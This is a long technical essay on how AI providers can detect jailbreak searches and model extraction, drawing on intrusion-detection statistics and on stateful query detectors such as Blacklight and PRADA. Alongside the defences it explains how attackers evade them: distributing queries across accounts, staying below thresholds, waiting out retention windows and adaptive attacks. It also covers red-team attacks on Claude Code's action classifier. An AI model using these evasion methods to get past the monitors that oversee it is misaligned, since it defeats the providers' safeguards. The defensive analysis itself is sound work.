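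An alarm triggered by two refusals in a row would flag a large share of honest users, mainly because people who think the service misunderstood them often rephrase the question and try again. The classifier that blocked the first version is likely to block the second, so refusals are not independent. If they were, an honest user with a 2% refusal rate would receive two in a row in only one of every 2,500 pairs of consecutive requests, and would have about a 4% chance of an alarm within 100 requests. If a refusal instead has a 50% chance of being followed by another, and the overall rate is still 2%, that chance rises to about 40%.

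Jung and colleagues knew that their test assumed independent outcomes. When one outcome affects the next, the correct ratio uses the probability of the whole sequence. In the illustration, suppose that after one refusal a prober's next request fails 80% of the time and an honest user's fails 50% of the time. The second refusal then multiplies Λ by 1.6 instead of 30, and Λ passes 99 only after four refusals in a row. The source of these probabilities matters more than the formula, and a provider would have to measure them on its own traffic.

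Failed password logins provide good evidence of this kind of dependence. Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, studied eight years of logins at the Berkeley laboratory that was the larger site in the scanning study. They removed the attackers and counted how many of every 100 login attempts failed. The average for 2005 to 2008 was 7, with a standard deviation of 4.2. If failures were independent, the same average would give a standard deviation of about 2.6. The beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure rate vary, fitted the data much better. The researchers attribute this to some users failing more often than others and to one failure changing the odds of the next. A person who has forgotten the password will probably fail again, while a person who mistyped it will probably succeed on the next attempt.

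These records also show that, in rare cases, legitimate users failed more than ten times before they got in. The researchers examined the cases with more than 20 failures and found that all of them were automated scripts with a wrong password. For this reason Herley and Schechter (2019), in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*, advise counting distinct failures, so that a script that keeps sending the same wrong password counts only once.

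That advice only partly carries over. A provider can safely treat a program that keeps resending one refused request as a single failure. But if it also merges different wordings of the same request, it discards the main evidence of a jailbreak search. Network scanners move on to a new address after each failure, while someone searching for a jailbreak keeps rewording the same question. Refusal counts therefore can't distinguish a frustrated customer from the early stage of a search, so the provider also has to look at how the wordings change.

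Attackers can also use successes to offset their failures. In the illustration, the test accepts an account as benign after six allowed requests in a row. On networks, Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a scanner can lower its score by mixing in connections that it knows will succeed. Mell and Harang (2013) found that an attacker who knows about the test can scan an entire network at high speed without detection, and they proposed three improvements. Nearly everyone knows some requests that an AI model will answer, so allowed requests should earn an account little credit. One remedy is to never let Λ fall below 1, so that an account can't build up credit against later refusals. This causes more false alarms, because the test then never accepts an honest user as benign and stops.

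### Slow attempts and attempts spread over many sources

Simple Scan deletes its record of a source after 15 quiet minutes, so a scanner that tries one address an hour never reaches the limit. The original threshold random walk has no time window, but Alsaleh and van Oorschot describe a version built into Bro 1.4 in which a source's ratio expired half an hour after its last change. Sharma explains that keeping records longer means storing data on more sources and letting unrelated failures by honest users accumulate until they resemble a scan.

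An AI provider has one advantage, which is that its users have accounts, so it can count each user's refusals for months. But it can't use a fixed limit over that long a period, because a customer who sends 50 requests a day and is refused 2% of the time will collect about 30 refusals in a month. The provider has to compare each user's refusals with the number expected for that volume and type of use.

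An attacker who spreads attempts over many sources evades even a detector that keeps a long history of each source. In Sharma's example, 50 sources each try a handful of machines, and none comes near the limit, though together they cover the network. Jung and colleagues doubted that their test could be adapted to detect such attacks, because it tracks each source's successes and failures separately. They suggested that a later step might combine many weak signals from different sources.

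Password guessing shows how much an attacker can do while staying under a per-account limit. Herley and Schechter distinguish depth-first attacks, which send many guesses at a few accounts, from breadth-first attacks, which send a few guesses at a great many accounts. Locking an account after, say, three wrong passwords stops only the first type. About 100 common passwords open roughly 5% of accounts, so attackers can succeed by trying a few of them on every account. Against a provider with hundreds of millions of accounts, they can send millions or even billions of guesses without triggering a lockout.

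Counting failures by internet address instead of by account helps only if attackers have few addresses. Herley and Schechter note that many attackers have millions, some of which honest users share. They also cite a university study by Brostoff and Sasse, which found that raising the lockout limit from three attempts to ten would have locked out far fewer legitimate users and let through hardly any more attackers. The stricter limit therefore added very little protection, at least against guesses aimed at a single account.

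These attacks can be very slow. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a system that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, never more than 20 an hour, with 138 of them from unique addresses. No single source stood out, but the order of the attempts exposed the campaign because the sources worked through the alphabet almost perfectly in sync.

#### Counting across a whole site

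Javed and Paxson looked for such campaigns by ignoring individual sources at first and watching the failure rate of the whole laboratory. They divided logins into groups of 100 and counted the failures in each group, *Y*. After each group they updated a running total:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *Y* − 7 − 5)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test can catch small, lasting increases in failures, even when no single group looks unusual. For each group, the test subtracts 12 from the number of failures and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. The 12 is the normal number of failures, 7, plus 5, which is half the increase the test is designed to detect. The total normally stays near zero. If the average rises from 7 failures to 17, the total grows by about 5 per group, and an alarm sounds when it passes 20.

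Before using the detector, the researchers calculated how the threshold affects both kinds of error.

| Threshold | Groups until a real attack triggers an alarm | Groups until a false alarm, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 144 |
| 20 | 5 | 3,720 |
| 30 | 7 | about 100,000 |
| 40 | 9 | about 2.6 million |

Raising the threshold by 10 delays detection by only two groups and makes false alarms about 26 times rarer. The calculation is somewhat optimistic, however. At the laboratory's rate of five groups a day, a threshold of 20 should give one false alarm every two years (the paper gives two a year), or about four in eight years. In the data with the attackers removed, there were 12 false alarms.

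With this threshold, the detector and a second step that sorted the sources flagged 99 periods as attacks, nine of them wrongly. In these periods the researchers identified 9,306 attacking machines and mistook 37 benign ones for attackers. One campaign lasted about a month and a half, and two of the attacking machines broke in. A detector that judged one source at a time would have missed all the attacks. The researchers grouped sources, partly by hand, by checking whether they tried the same usernames or servers. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, propose grouping sources by the software they appear to use.

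Even so, an attacker could make about 45 attempts a day at this laboratory without detection, on average. The number is that low only because the laboratory is small. Suppose an AI service handles 100 million requests a day. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on Cunningham and colleagues' final system, and if the service refused that many extra requests in one day, its overall refusal rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points. With so much traffic, chance variation is small enough that this rise would be measurable, but a news story or a popular new application could easily cause a larger one. Site-wide counts are therefore more useful when limited to narrow groups, such as refusals in one policy area, where normal traffic is low and a campaign makes up more of the total.

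### Rare attackers and false alarms

When attackers are rare, even a detector with low error rates raises mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example where only 18 of 118 flagged accounts belonged to attackers. Overlooking how rare attackers are is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that because of this rarity, the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful an intrusion detector can be.

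Suppose an AI service has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to probers, and its detector catches 90% of those 100. The detector raises 90 true alarms whatever its false-positive rate, but the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on that rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
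| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

At five minutes per case, human reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours to examine the alarms at a 1% false-alarm rate, and about 90 hours at 0.01%. The threshold random walk's standard setting worked well at the Berkeley laboratories but would therefore be useless here. The workload also depends on how often the detector starts afresh. If it does so every week, a rate of 0.01% produces about 1,000 new false alarms weekly.

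The calculation also gives the right threshold. Herley and Schechter write the rule in terms of odds:

odds that the source is malicious = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

With 100 probers among 10 million accounts, the odds before any evidence are about 1 to 100,000. A likelihood ratio of 99 raises them to about 1 to 1,000. Even odds require a likelihood ratio Λ of about 100,000. Reaching that takes four refusals in a row in the illustration with independent refusals, and 19 with the more realistic factor of 1.6 for each repeated refusal.

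A search against strong safeguards produces far more than 19 refusals. The red-teamers who attacked Cunningham and colleagues' final system received at least 9,900 for their single high-risk discovery. The account that received 240 refusals in one afternoon would also have passed 19 early on. Where safeguards are weak, a limit of 19 is too high, because the best jailbreak method in Brown and colleagues' experiments usually needed no more than twelve calls per question. An attacker with many accounts could also stay below 19 on each.

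The provider seldom knows how many attackers it has. In an example from Herley and Schechter, failed logins that used one of the 100 most common passwords might make up 95% of malicious requests and only 0.5% of legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of 190. Such a request is almost certainly an attack if half of all traffic is malicious, but the chance falls to about 66% if only 1% is. The malicious share can vary that much between times or groups of addresses, so a fixed threshold is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient.

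They solve this by estimating the share from the traffic itself, assuming that attackers rarely log in successfully and that legitimate behavior changes slowly. These assumptions let them estimate the ratio of bad to good traffic in any group of requests, find the groups with the fewest attacks, and use those groups to learn what normal traffic looks like. They can then calculate the odds that a new request is an attack. The estimates remain reliable even if these groups still contain some attack traffic.

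The first assumption fits some AI attacks better than others. Nearly all forbidden requests fail in a jailbreak search against strong safeguards, but nearly all requests succeed in model extraction and careful decomposition attacks, so the method would underestimate those. AI providers can often tell what a person wanted by reading a sequence of their refused prompts, whereas password services can't tell whether a single login was an attack from its time and address. An AI provider can therefore review a random sample of flagged accounts to estimate how many of its alarms are true.

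Even accurate alarms are of little use if nobody can act on them. The threshold random walk flagged nearly 14,000 sources in one day at LBL, where the existing rule had flagged 122, and the laboratory's blocking system couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for companies, where acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring alarms makes the detector pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which govern how long to wait before responding to alarms. For an AI service, waiting adds little risk when the next few requests will probably be refused anyway, but a lot when one success would do serious harm.

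### Counting rules in use on AI services

Published rules for AI services use fixed counts, much like Simple Scan. The security company Elastic publishes two such rules for Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies use hosted models. Bedrock customers can set up guardrails, which are filters for forbidden topics and harmful content. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* raises an alert when one user has more than one violation within 60 minutes. It keeps a separate count for each combination of user, model and account. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* requires more than five high-confidence blocks within 60 minutes, each in one of six categories, such as violence, hate or attempts to manipulate the model through its prompt.

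Elastic gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for either rule, so they can only be compared by calculation. Suppose an honest user sends 20 requests in an hour and the filter blocks 2% of such requests, all with high confidence. The table shows the chance of an alert, first if blocks are independent and then if each block has a 50% chance of being followed by another.

| Rule | Independent blocks | Clustered blocks |
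| --- | --- | --- |
| More than one in 60 minutes | 6% | 10% |
| More than five in 60 minutes | 2 in a million | 7 in a thousand |

The higher limit is much better in both columns, but clustering increases its false alarms more than three thousandfold, so an operator who chose it by assuming independence would get far more false alarms than expected. Real filters may block far fewer than 2% of honest requests, especially with high confidence, so these figures are more useful for showing the effect of clustering than for judging the rules themselves.

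The lower limit may still suit a company that watches a few hundred employees, since even 10% of them is a manageable number of cases. On a public service with millions of accounts, the same limit would flag more cases than reviewers could handle. Elastic treats both alerts as reasons to investigate, and tells the analyst to read the user's prompts and answers from the last 24 hours and check whether the user was testing a new model or an updated policy.

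OpenAI's rule for organizations that repeatedly send high-risk requests is also a counting rule, but OpenAI hasn't published the number of requests that triggers it.

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming, which carries out tasks by running commands. In its auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. These limits are meant for an agent that can't make progress, not for identifying attackers. Using both kinds of limit is still sensible for refusals, because a limit on consecutive refusals responds to a burst, while a limit on the total responds to refusals scattered among successes.

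In a study described in the post, with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers rejected 13.6%. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic reports no test of the limits of three and twenty, but one customer, the software company Gusto, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, so a limit of one would clearly have been too low.

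Handing control back to the user also has a weakness. In the same study, testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Users might pay closer attention after a series of blocks, but the study didn't test that. If they don't, the limit replaces a check that catches most dangerous commands with a user who catches few.

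## Spotting requests that are slight variations of earlier ones

Stateful detection raises an alarm when a new request closely resembles earlier ones. Unlike a count of refusals, it uses the content of the requests.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a picture. The attacker wants an adversarial example, which is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. An attacker who can only send images and read the labels usually has to try thousands of slightly different versions to find one. Someone searching for a jailbreak leaves a similar trace, because they send the same forbidden request in many wordings.

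### Distance to the nearest earlier requests

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that works account by account:

1. Store each user's images for a limited time, or up to a limited number.
2. Turn every image into an embedding, here a list of 256 numbers, so that similar images lie close together.
3. For each new image, find the *k* earlier images from the same user with the nearest embeddings, and average the *k* distances.
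4. Raise an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.
5. After an alarm, clear the store and ban the account, either at once or after a random number of further requests.

As a small example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, *k* is 3 and the threshold is 1.5. A user has sent five requests, and the next one is either A, at (2, 2), or B, at (7, 7).

| Earlier request | Distance to A | Distance to B |
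| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 8.49 |
| (1, 2) | 1.00 | 7.81 |
| (2, 1) | 1.00 | 7.81 |
| (8, 3) | 6.08 | 4.12 |
| (5, 9) | 7.62 | 2.83 |
| Mean of the three smallest | 1.14 | 4.92 |

Request A raises an alarm and B doesn't. A single close match would not have triggered one, because the other two distances would have pulled the average up.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the classifier's training images, sent in random order, would fall below it. That is ten false alarms per 10,000 ordinary images. They chose *k* = 50. A larger *k* allows a higher threshold at the same false-positive rate, but this benefit leveled off beyond about 50, and the detector can't act until a user has sent *k* images.

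At that rate, a customer who sends 1,000 images gets one false alarm on average, and the prescribed response is to cancel the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. Their test data also makes the method look better than it is, because one customer's requests are often more closely related than the random training images used in the test.

The detector did very well against unmodified attacks. One attack needed an average of 325,200 queries to produce an adversarial example and set off 6,377 alarms. The boundary attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks averaged one alarm every 51 queries, so the detector reacted almost as soon as it had 50 earlier images to compare. If the attacker loses an account with every alarm, the boundary attack uses up an average of 288 accounts to produce one adversarial image.

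The choice of embedding made a large difference once attackers disguised their images. Chen and colleagues trained theirs to place a picture close to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of itself. Against the most effective disguise they found, the detector still raised 97 alarms per successful attack, while a version that compared raw pixels raised 12.

An attacker with one account could try to avoid alarms by waiting for the service to delete its stored images. If the service keeps images for 100 hours, the same disguised attack would take more than a year. By the paper's estimate, even a customer who sends 1,800 images a minute without pause would add at most $0.14 a month in storage costs.

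The timing of a ban also gives an attacker information. The earlier estimate of one bit per account for a silent monitor counts only whether the account survives. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker who also sees which request led to the ban can learn about 5.6 bits per account. They still expect that learning how the detector judges similarity would take thousands of accounts. A provider can lower the figure to at most 4.4 bits by delaying each ban until the account's number of requests reaches the next power of two, but a direct attack might then need only half as many accounts.

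### Fingerprints compared across all accounts

An attacker with many accounts can continue despite bans. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in which an attacker sent 328 queries and moved to a new account after each ban. Chen and colleagues' detector stopped six of the queries, but the model answered the other 322, enough for the attack to succeed.

Blacklight therefore compares each request with everything in the store, regardless of which account sent it, and rejects close matches without banning anyone. An honest user loses one answer to a false alarm, and an attacker gains nothing by opening a new account.

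Comparing embeddings across all accounts would have been too slow. With a million stored images, the older method took 12 seconds per query on the researchers' machine, while the classifier itself took 50 milliseconds. Blacklight uses fingerprints instead:

1. Add a secret random offset to each pixel value, then round coarsely, in steps of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image, one value at a time. A small image of 3,072 values gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
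3. Put each window through a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same input but can't practically be run backwards.
4. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Reject the image if more than 25 of its 50 numbers match those of any one stored fingerprint.

Rounding erases most small changes. Each value that still differs after rounding affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, or 0.7%, so two nearly identical images keep nearly identical fingerprints. The attacker can't predict which 50 windows will go into the fingerprint. Because the store works like an index of hashes, a lookup takes about the same time however many images it holds. For small images, the whole check took 4 to 8 milliseconds.

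Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight on eight attacks against four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually after two to eight queries, although the boundary attack took 18 to 42 on average. When detected queries were rejected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. After removing exact duplicates, they also measured how often similar but harmless images triggered a detection.

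| Harmless images | Share flagged |
| --- | --- |
| A million varied images from the ImageNet collection | 0.37% |
| 80,000 Flickr photos for each of 20 search words | 0.37% on average, 1.01% for the worst word |
| About 554,000 frames from videos of celebrities | 1.74% |

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later ran Blacklight against an attack called SurFree. Blacklight flagged between 3% and 16% of the attack's queries, depending on the classifier, compared with 97% to 98% in the original tests. Much of the gap may be because the new attackers accepted any wrong label, while the original ones had to produce a particular one. A detector's results against one version of an attack are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against the next version.

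### Judging the whole sequence

Blacklight flags a request only if it closely matches an earlier one. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping every request just below the similarity threshold, even if hundreds of them moderately resemble each other. Several newer detectors instead look for a pattern across the sequence of requests.

#### Graphs of related requests

Query Provenance Analysis links each new image to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is too low to be meaningful. Linked images form clusters. Each link's weight is the share of fingerprint values the two images have in common, from 0 to 1, and a cluster's score is the sum of its weights. Forty-one images joined by 40 links of 0.3 score 12, while two almost identical holiday photos joined by a link of 0.9 score 0.9.

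The system then applies Grubbs's test, which checks whether the highest value in a group is an outlier:

*G* = (highest score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

The cluster is suspicious if *G* exceeds a critical value that depends on the number of clusters. The test repeats on the remaining clusters until it finds no more outliers. A small neural network then checks the shape of each suspicious cluster, because attacks tend to produce a burst of variations around one image, then move to the next image and produce another burst.

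Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on six attacks and four sets of images. On average, it flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of harmless ones. Blacklight flagged 71% and 0.77% in the same tests, though most of its false-positive average comes from one combination of attack and image set, in which it flagged 13% of harmless images. The newer system needed about 20 queries to react, compared with five for Blacklight. Those 15 extra queries hardly matter for a jailbreak search against strong safeguards, but they could matter a great deal where a search typically succeeds within a dozen attempts.

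#### Similarity between successive changes

*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a detector that compares the changes from one query to the next, using a measure called Delta Similarity. These changes may follow a pattern even when the queries themselves look different. The detector caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than existing defenses in tests on eight attacks, including some by attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it.

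For text, the equivalent would be a series of similar edits, such as repeatedly reframing the same request. Looking for this pattern might help distinguish attacks from application templates, where only a name or a date varies, if those variations look different from an attacker's edits.

#### Requests near the decision boundary

Another method uses the classifier's confidence instead of the similarity between requests. If the two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities, the image lies close to the decision boundary, and an account that sends many such images is probably exploring that boundary. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) describe this method in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, but object that the warning may come too late, since an attacker who has reached the boundary is already close to success. The method also monitors each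 account separately, so an attacker could evade it by spreading requests across several accounts.

A provider can look for probing of a refusal classifier by counting requests that score near the blocking threshold. But if the provider deliberately blocks a margin of harmless requests, as Anthropic does, honest biologists and security engineers will also send requests that score near the threshold. The provider would have to use their normal rate of borderline scores as the baseline.

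#### The timing of classifier scores

Lee and colleagues' detector first groups similar images, using a looser threshold than Blacklight's, and then examines the order of the classifier's scores. In a harmless group, such as stills from a security camera, they expect each score to be of little help in predicting the next. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores drift.

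They measure this drift with the Ljung–Box test. For *n* scores, it computes

*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) × the sum of *r*ₕ²/(*n* − *h*) for *h* = 1, 2, …, *m*

where *r*ₕ is the correlation between scores *h* places apart and *m* is the largest gap considered. Take 15 scores and only neighboring pairs, so *m* = 1. A correlation of 0.6 gives *Q* ≈ 6.6, which unrelated scores would reach only about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives *Q* ≈ 0.7, which they would reach about 39% of the time. The detector raises an alarm when this probability is below 2.5%, and it waits until a group has at least 15 images.

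In one test, Lee and colleagues gave the detectors 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones for each of two image collections. A third of the harmless sequences consisted of camera stills, and another third consisted of noisy copies of one picture. Their detector flagged every attack and no harmless sequence. Blacklight with its default settings also flagged every attack, but flagged 197 of the 300 harmless sequences for one collection and 190 for the other. This is consistent with the low rate at which Blacklight flagged video frames in its original tests, because a sequence of 50 stills offers many chances for a match.

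Detection was harder when Lee and colleagues hid attacks among ordinary images and camera stills. Their detector caught 98% to 100% of attack queries. It flagged no harmless images from the simpler collection, but it flagged an average of 6% from the more varied one, and 9% in the worst case. At a 6% rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would get 6 million false alarms, too many to act on, although few services receive as many near-identical images as this test contained.

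### The limit on detection at a given false-positive rate

All detectors based on similarity need a threshold, and Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that it forces a compromise. In the simplest version of their model, an input is a single number. The detector rounds it to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier input rounded to the same one. Each ordinary input lies near a different whole number. The attacker takes an ordinary input and adds random changes with standard deviation *β*. If *α* is the false-positive rate, then

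detection rate ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/*β*))(1 − *α*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The factor 2(1 − Φ(0.5/*β*)) is the chance that a change exceeds half a unit, enough to push an input from the middle of its rounding interval into another.

| Size of the attacker's changes (*β*) | Highest possible detection rate, 1% false positives | Highest possible detection rate, 10% false positives |
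| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 95% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 71% |
| 1 | 39% | 44% |

Tolerating ten times as many false alarms raises the limit by a few points at most. The size of the attacker's changes affects the limit far more.

The general version covers any embedding that roughly preserves distances. Let *M* be the average distance between ordinary inputs, and *R* the ratio between the most and the least that the embedding stretches a distance. Then

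detection rate ≤ probability that the attacker's change is no longer than *RM*/(1 − *α*)

Since *R* is at least 1, this limits detection only when the attacker's changes are about as large as the usual distance between unrelated requests. For small changes the theorem allows nearly perfect detection, so it can't explain failures there.

Hooda and colleagues measured the trade-off between detection and false positives for Blacklight and a similar detector on collections of a million images. For a given size of change to the image, they could raise the detection rate only by accepting more false positives, and larger changes worsened this trade-off. Larger changes also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of how to alter the image next, so an attacker on an image classifier must choose between staying hidden and making progress.

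### Adaptive attackers and input randomization

Adaptive attackers have since defeated many of these detectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that one strong adaptive attack succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight, compared with 4.08% against Query Provenance Analysis. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses in detectors whose designers had claimed 100% robustness, including some weaknesses that several detectors shared.

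Ali and colleagues also tested a fix called input randomization, in which the service crops each image at random and enlarges the crop to the original size before processing it. The same image can then get a different result on each try, so the attacker can't easily tell whether an improvement came from a small change to the image or from the crop. Adding this step cut attack success by 26.5% in the best case, so a service shouldn't expect cropping alone to stop adaptive attackers.

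In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) added random noise to every query and showed that the protection depends on how large the noise is compared with the changes the attacker makes.

Randomizing a refusal classifier's verdicts could help attackers. Noise hinders attacks on image classifiers because they need many accurate comparisons, but someone searching for a jailbreak needs only one success, and a blocked prompt gets a new chance each time the attacker resends it. Identical prompts are the easiest for a stateful detector to find, so a provider that randomizes its verdicts should at least block repeats.

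### What carries over to text

Li, Shan and colleagues also adapted Blacklight to text. They replaced each word with its embedding, rounded the numbers, and took fingerprints as before. They tested this version on a film-review classifier against three attacks that alter words to change the classifier's output. Blacklight detected every attack at the second query and flagged more than 99.7% of all attack queries, with a false-positive rate of 0.49%. Without Blacklight, the attacks succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, after an average of 537 to 4,642 queries.

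The result shows that fingerprints work on text when most of the wording stays the same, as it does in best-of-N jailbreaking with small variants. However, none of the experiments above involved a jailbreak search, which differs considerably from what they tested.

Two text requests can ask nearly the same thing without sharing any words, as in "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" and "What household chemicals are dangerous together?" A fingerprint of word sequences would not match them. An embedding trained on meaning should place them close together, just as Chen and colleagues' embedding kept rotated pictures together. "Which mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which mushrooms are dangerous to eat?" share five of their six words but need opposite answers, and the embedding might place them close together as well.

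This also weakens the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues found. An attacker on an image classifier loses information by making large changes, but someone searching for a jailbreak may lose none by completely rewording a request. Rewording can even help if the new version happens to avoid whatever triggered the classifier.

Malware detection is a closer parallel than image classification. Malware classifiers take as input a list of yes-or-no features, such as which system functions a program uses. An attacker can't change a feature by a tiny amount and must keep the program working, so attackers usually add or swap whole features. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, found that similarity detectors built for other fields worked much less well on such attacks. Their system combines several signals, weighted by a trained model, including the distance between queries, the features they share,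 and how unusual each query looks. It reduced successful evasion by more than 80% for both Android and Windows malware. Text is also made of separate units and can be reworded without losing its purpose, which is a reason to combine similarity with other evidence there too.

The harder problem is that legitimate users also send similar requests. They resend a prompt to get a second answer, correct a typo, or add a sentence after a poor reply. Companies send thousands of copies of one template with a different customer's details in each. Rejecting the second of two similar requests, as Blacklight does, would make a chat service unusable. Even at the 0.49% false-positive rate from the film reviews, a service handling 100 million requests a day would wrongly reject 490,000 of them. The rate for chat would probably be higher, because successive drafts of one prompt are much more alike than reviews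 by different people.

A provider can exclude most ordinary templates and second drafts by comparing only requests that its classifier has refused or scored as borderline. It can then count how many distinct wordings of one request each account has tried. A customer who feels misunderstood might try three or four. Requests from the account with 240 refusals in one afternoon would form a single, far larger cluster. Cluster size shows how many refusals were for versions of the same request, which the refusal count alone does not, but the provider still has to measure how large honest customers' clusters get.

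The order of the classifier's scores is less useful for text than for images. An honest user who rephrases a wrongly blocked question is also trying to make it look less harmful, so their scores would drift downward as an attacker's would. Only the length of the sequence and the content of the request distinguish the honest user from the attacker.

Comparing requests across accounts also requires care. Blacklight can compare images regardless of which account sent them because unrelated people seldom send nearly identical photos. Unrelated people do send identical short questions, and after a news event thousands may ask the same forbidden one. Strangers who copy the same jailbreak prompt from a website would also be grouped together. A match across accounts is therefore stronger evidence of coordination when the prompts are long and unusual than when they are short, and stronger still if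 each account tries a variation that no other account has tried.

Some attackers don't send variations of earlier requests. Chen and colleagues point out that their detector can't detect attacks that are prepared on a substitute model and sent only once finished. It also doesn't help against an attacker who will accept any mistake. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so such an attacker would need only about 13 unrelated images to find an error. On an AI service, someone who asks about many different forbidden subjects and keeps whatever gets answered would also produce few close matches, though they would still accumulate refusals.

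## Testing whole windows of traffic

A model extraction campaign may contain no refusals and no near-copies of earlier requests, so counting failures and looking for variations would both miss it. The defender can instead test whether a whole batch of requests, which researchers call a window, differs from ordinary traffic. A window might hold the last 1,500 requests from one account, or the next 1,500 that the service receives from anyone.

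If 2% of ordinary requests are math word problems, a window of 1,500 requests should contain about 30, and chance will seldom move that number by more than 10 or so. If someone who wants to copy the model's mathematical ability fills 5% of the window with math problems, the count rises to about 104, even though each problem could be a student's homework. A defender counting math problems would notice at once, but defenders don't know in advance which subject an attacker wants, so they need a test that compares the whole mix of requests with the usual mix.

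### Distances between one client's requests

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), an early test of this kind, examines the sequence of requests that a single client sends to an image classifier. For each new image, it records the distance to the nearest earlier image that received the same label. The researchers expected an honest client's distances to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, because distances between random points in a bounded space nearly do. Attackers at the time sent some natural images and then many synthetic ones, made by changing earlier images by a controlled amount. Many of their distances were therefore almost equal, which put a spike in the curve.

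PRADA starts testing once it has more than 100 distances. It discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic for the rest:

*W* = (sum of *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² / sum of (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, *x̄* is the mean, and the constants *a*ᵢ reflect where the *i*-th smallest value would fall in a normal sample. *W* is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold.

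In the original tests on a classifier of handwritten digits, with the threshold at 0.96, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 130 of their 1,600 queries, soon after they switched to synthetic images at query 100. It took 5,560 queries to detect a third attack, which spent longer on random images. None of the simulated honest clients set off an alarm.

A traffic sign classifier was harder to protect. With a threshold of 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed an attack whose large changes happened to produce distances like those of natural images. A threshold of 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, but it also caused many false alarms when the simulated client was a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA might not be reliable everywhere.

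They also estimated that an attacker who knew the threshold could hide from PRADA by adding requests that served only to restore the bell curve, but would need at least three to ten of these for each useful one. Suitable images were difficult to produce, and several simple methods failed. However, splitting the work among enough clients defeats PRADA, as it does other detectors that judge each client separately. Sending natural images also works. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA hardly reacts to KnockoffNets, an attack that copies a classifier using ordinary photographs.

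SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, also judges accounts. It uses a trained encoder to find pairs of similar images among an account's requests, and treats an account with too many such pairs as an attacker. According to Liu and colleagues, the SEAT paper reported false positives for fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts, and found that attackers who adapted to the method needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

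Liu and colleagues applied the original PRADA and SEAT methods to text, and neither reliably distinguished attackers from honest users. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, while SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%. Both methods look for traces of how attackers generate synthetic images, but someone copying a language model can send ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, which lack those traces.

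### Comparing a window with ordinary traffic

Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption that benign requests follow a particular curve. Their detector compares the incoming window directly with a sample of past benign traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

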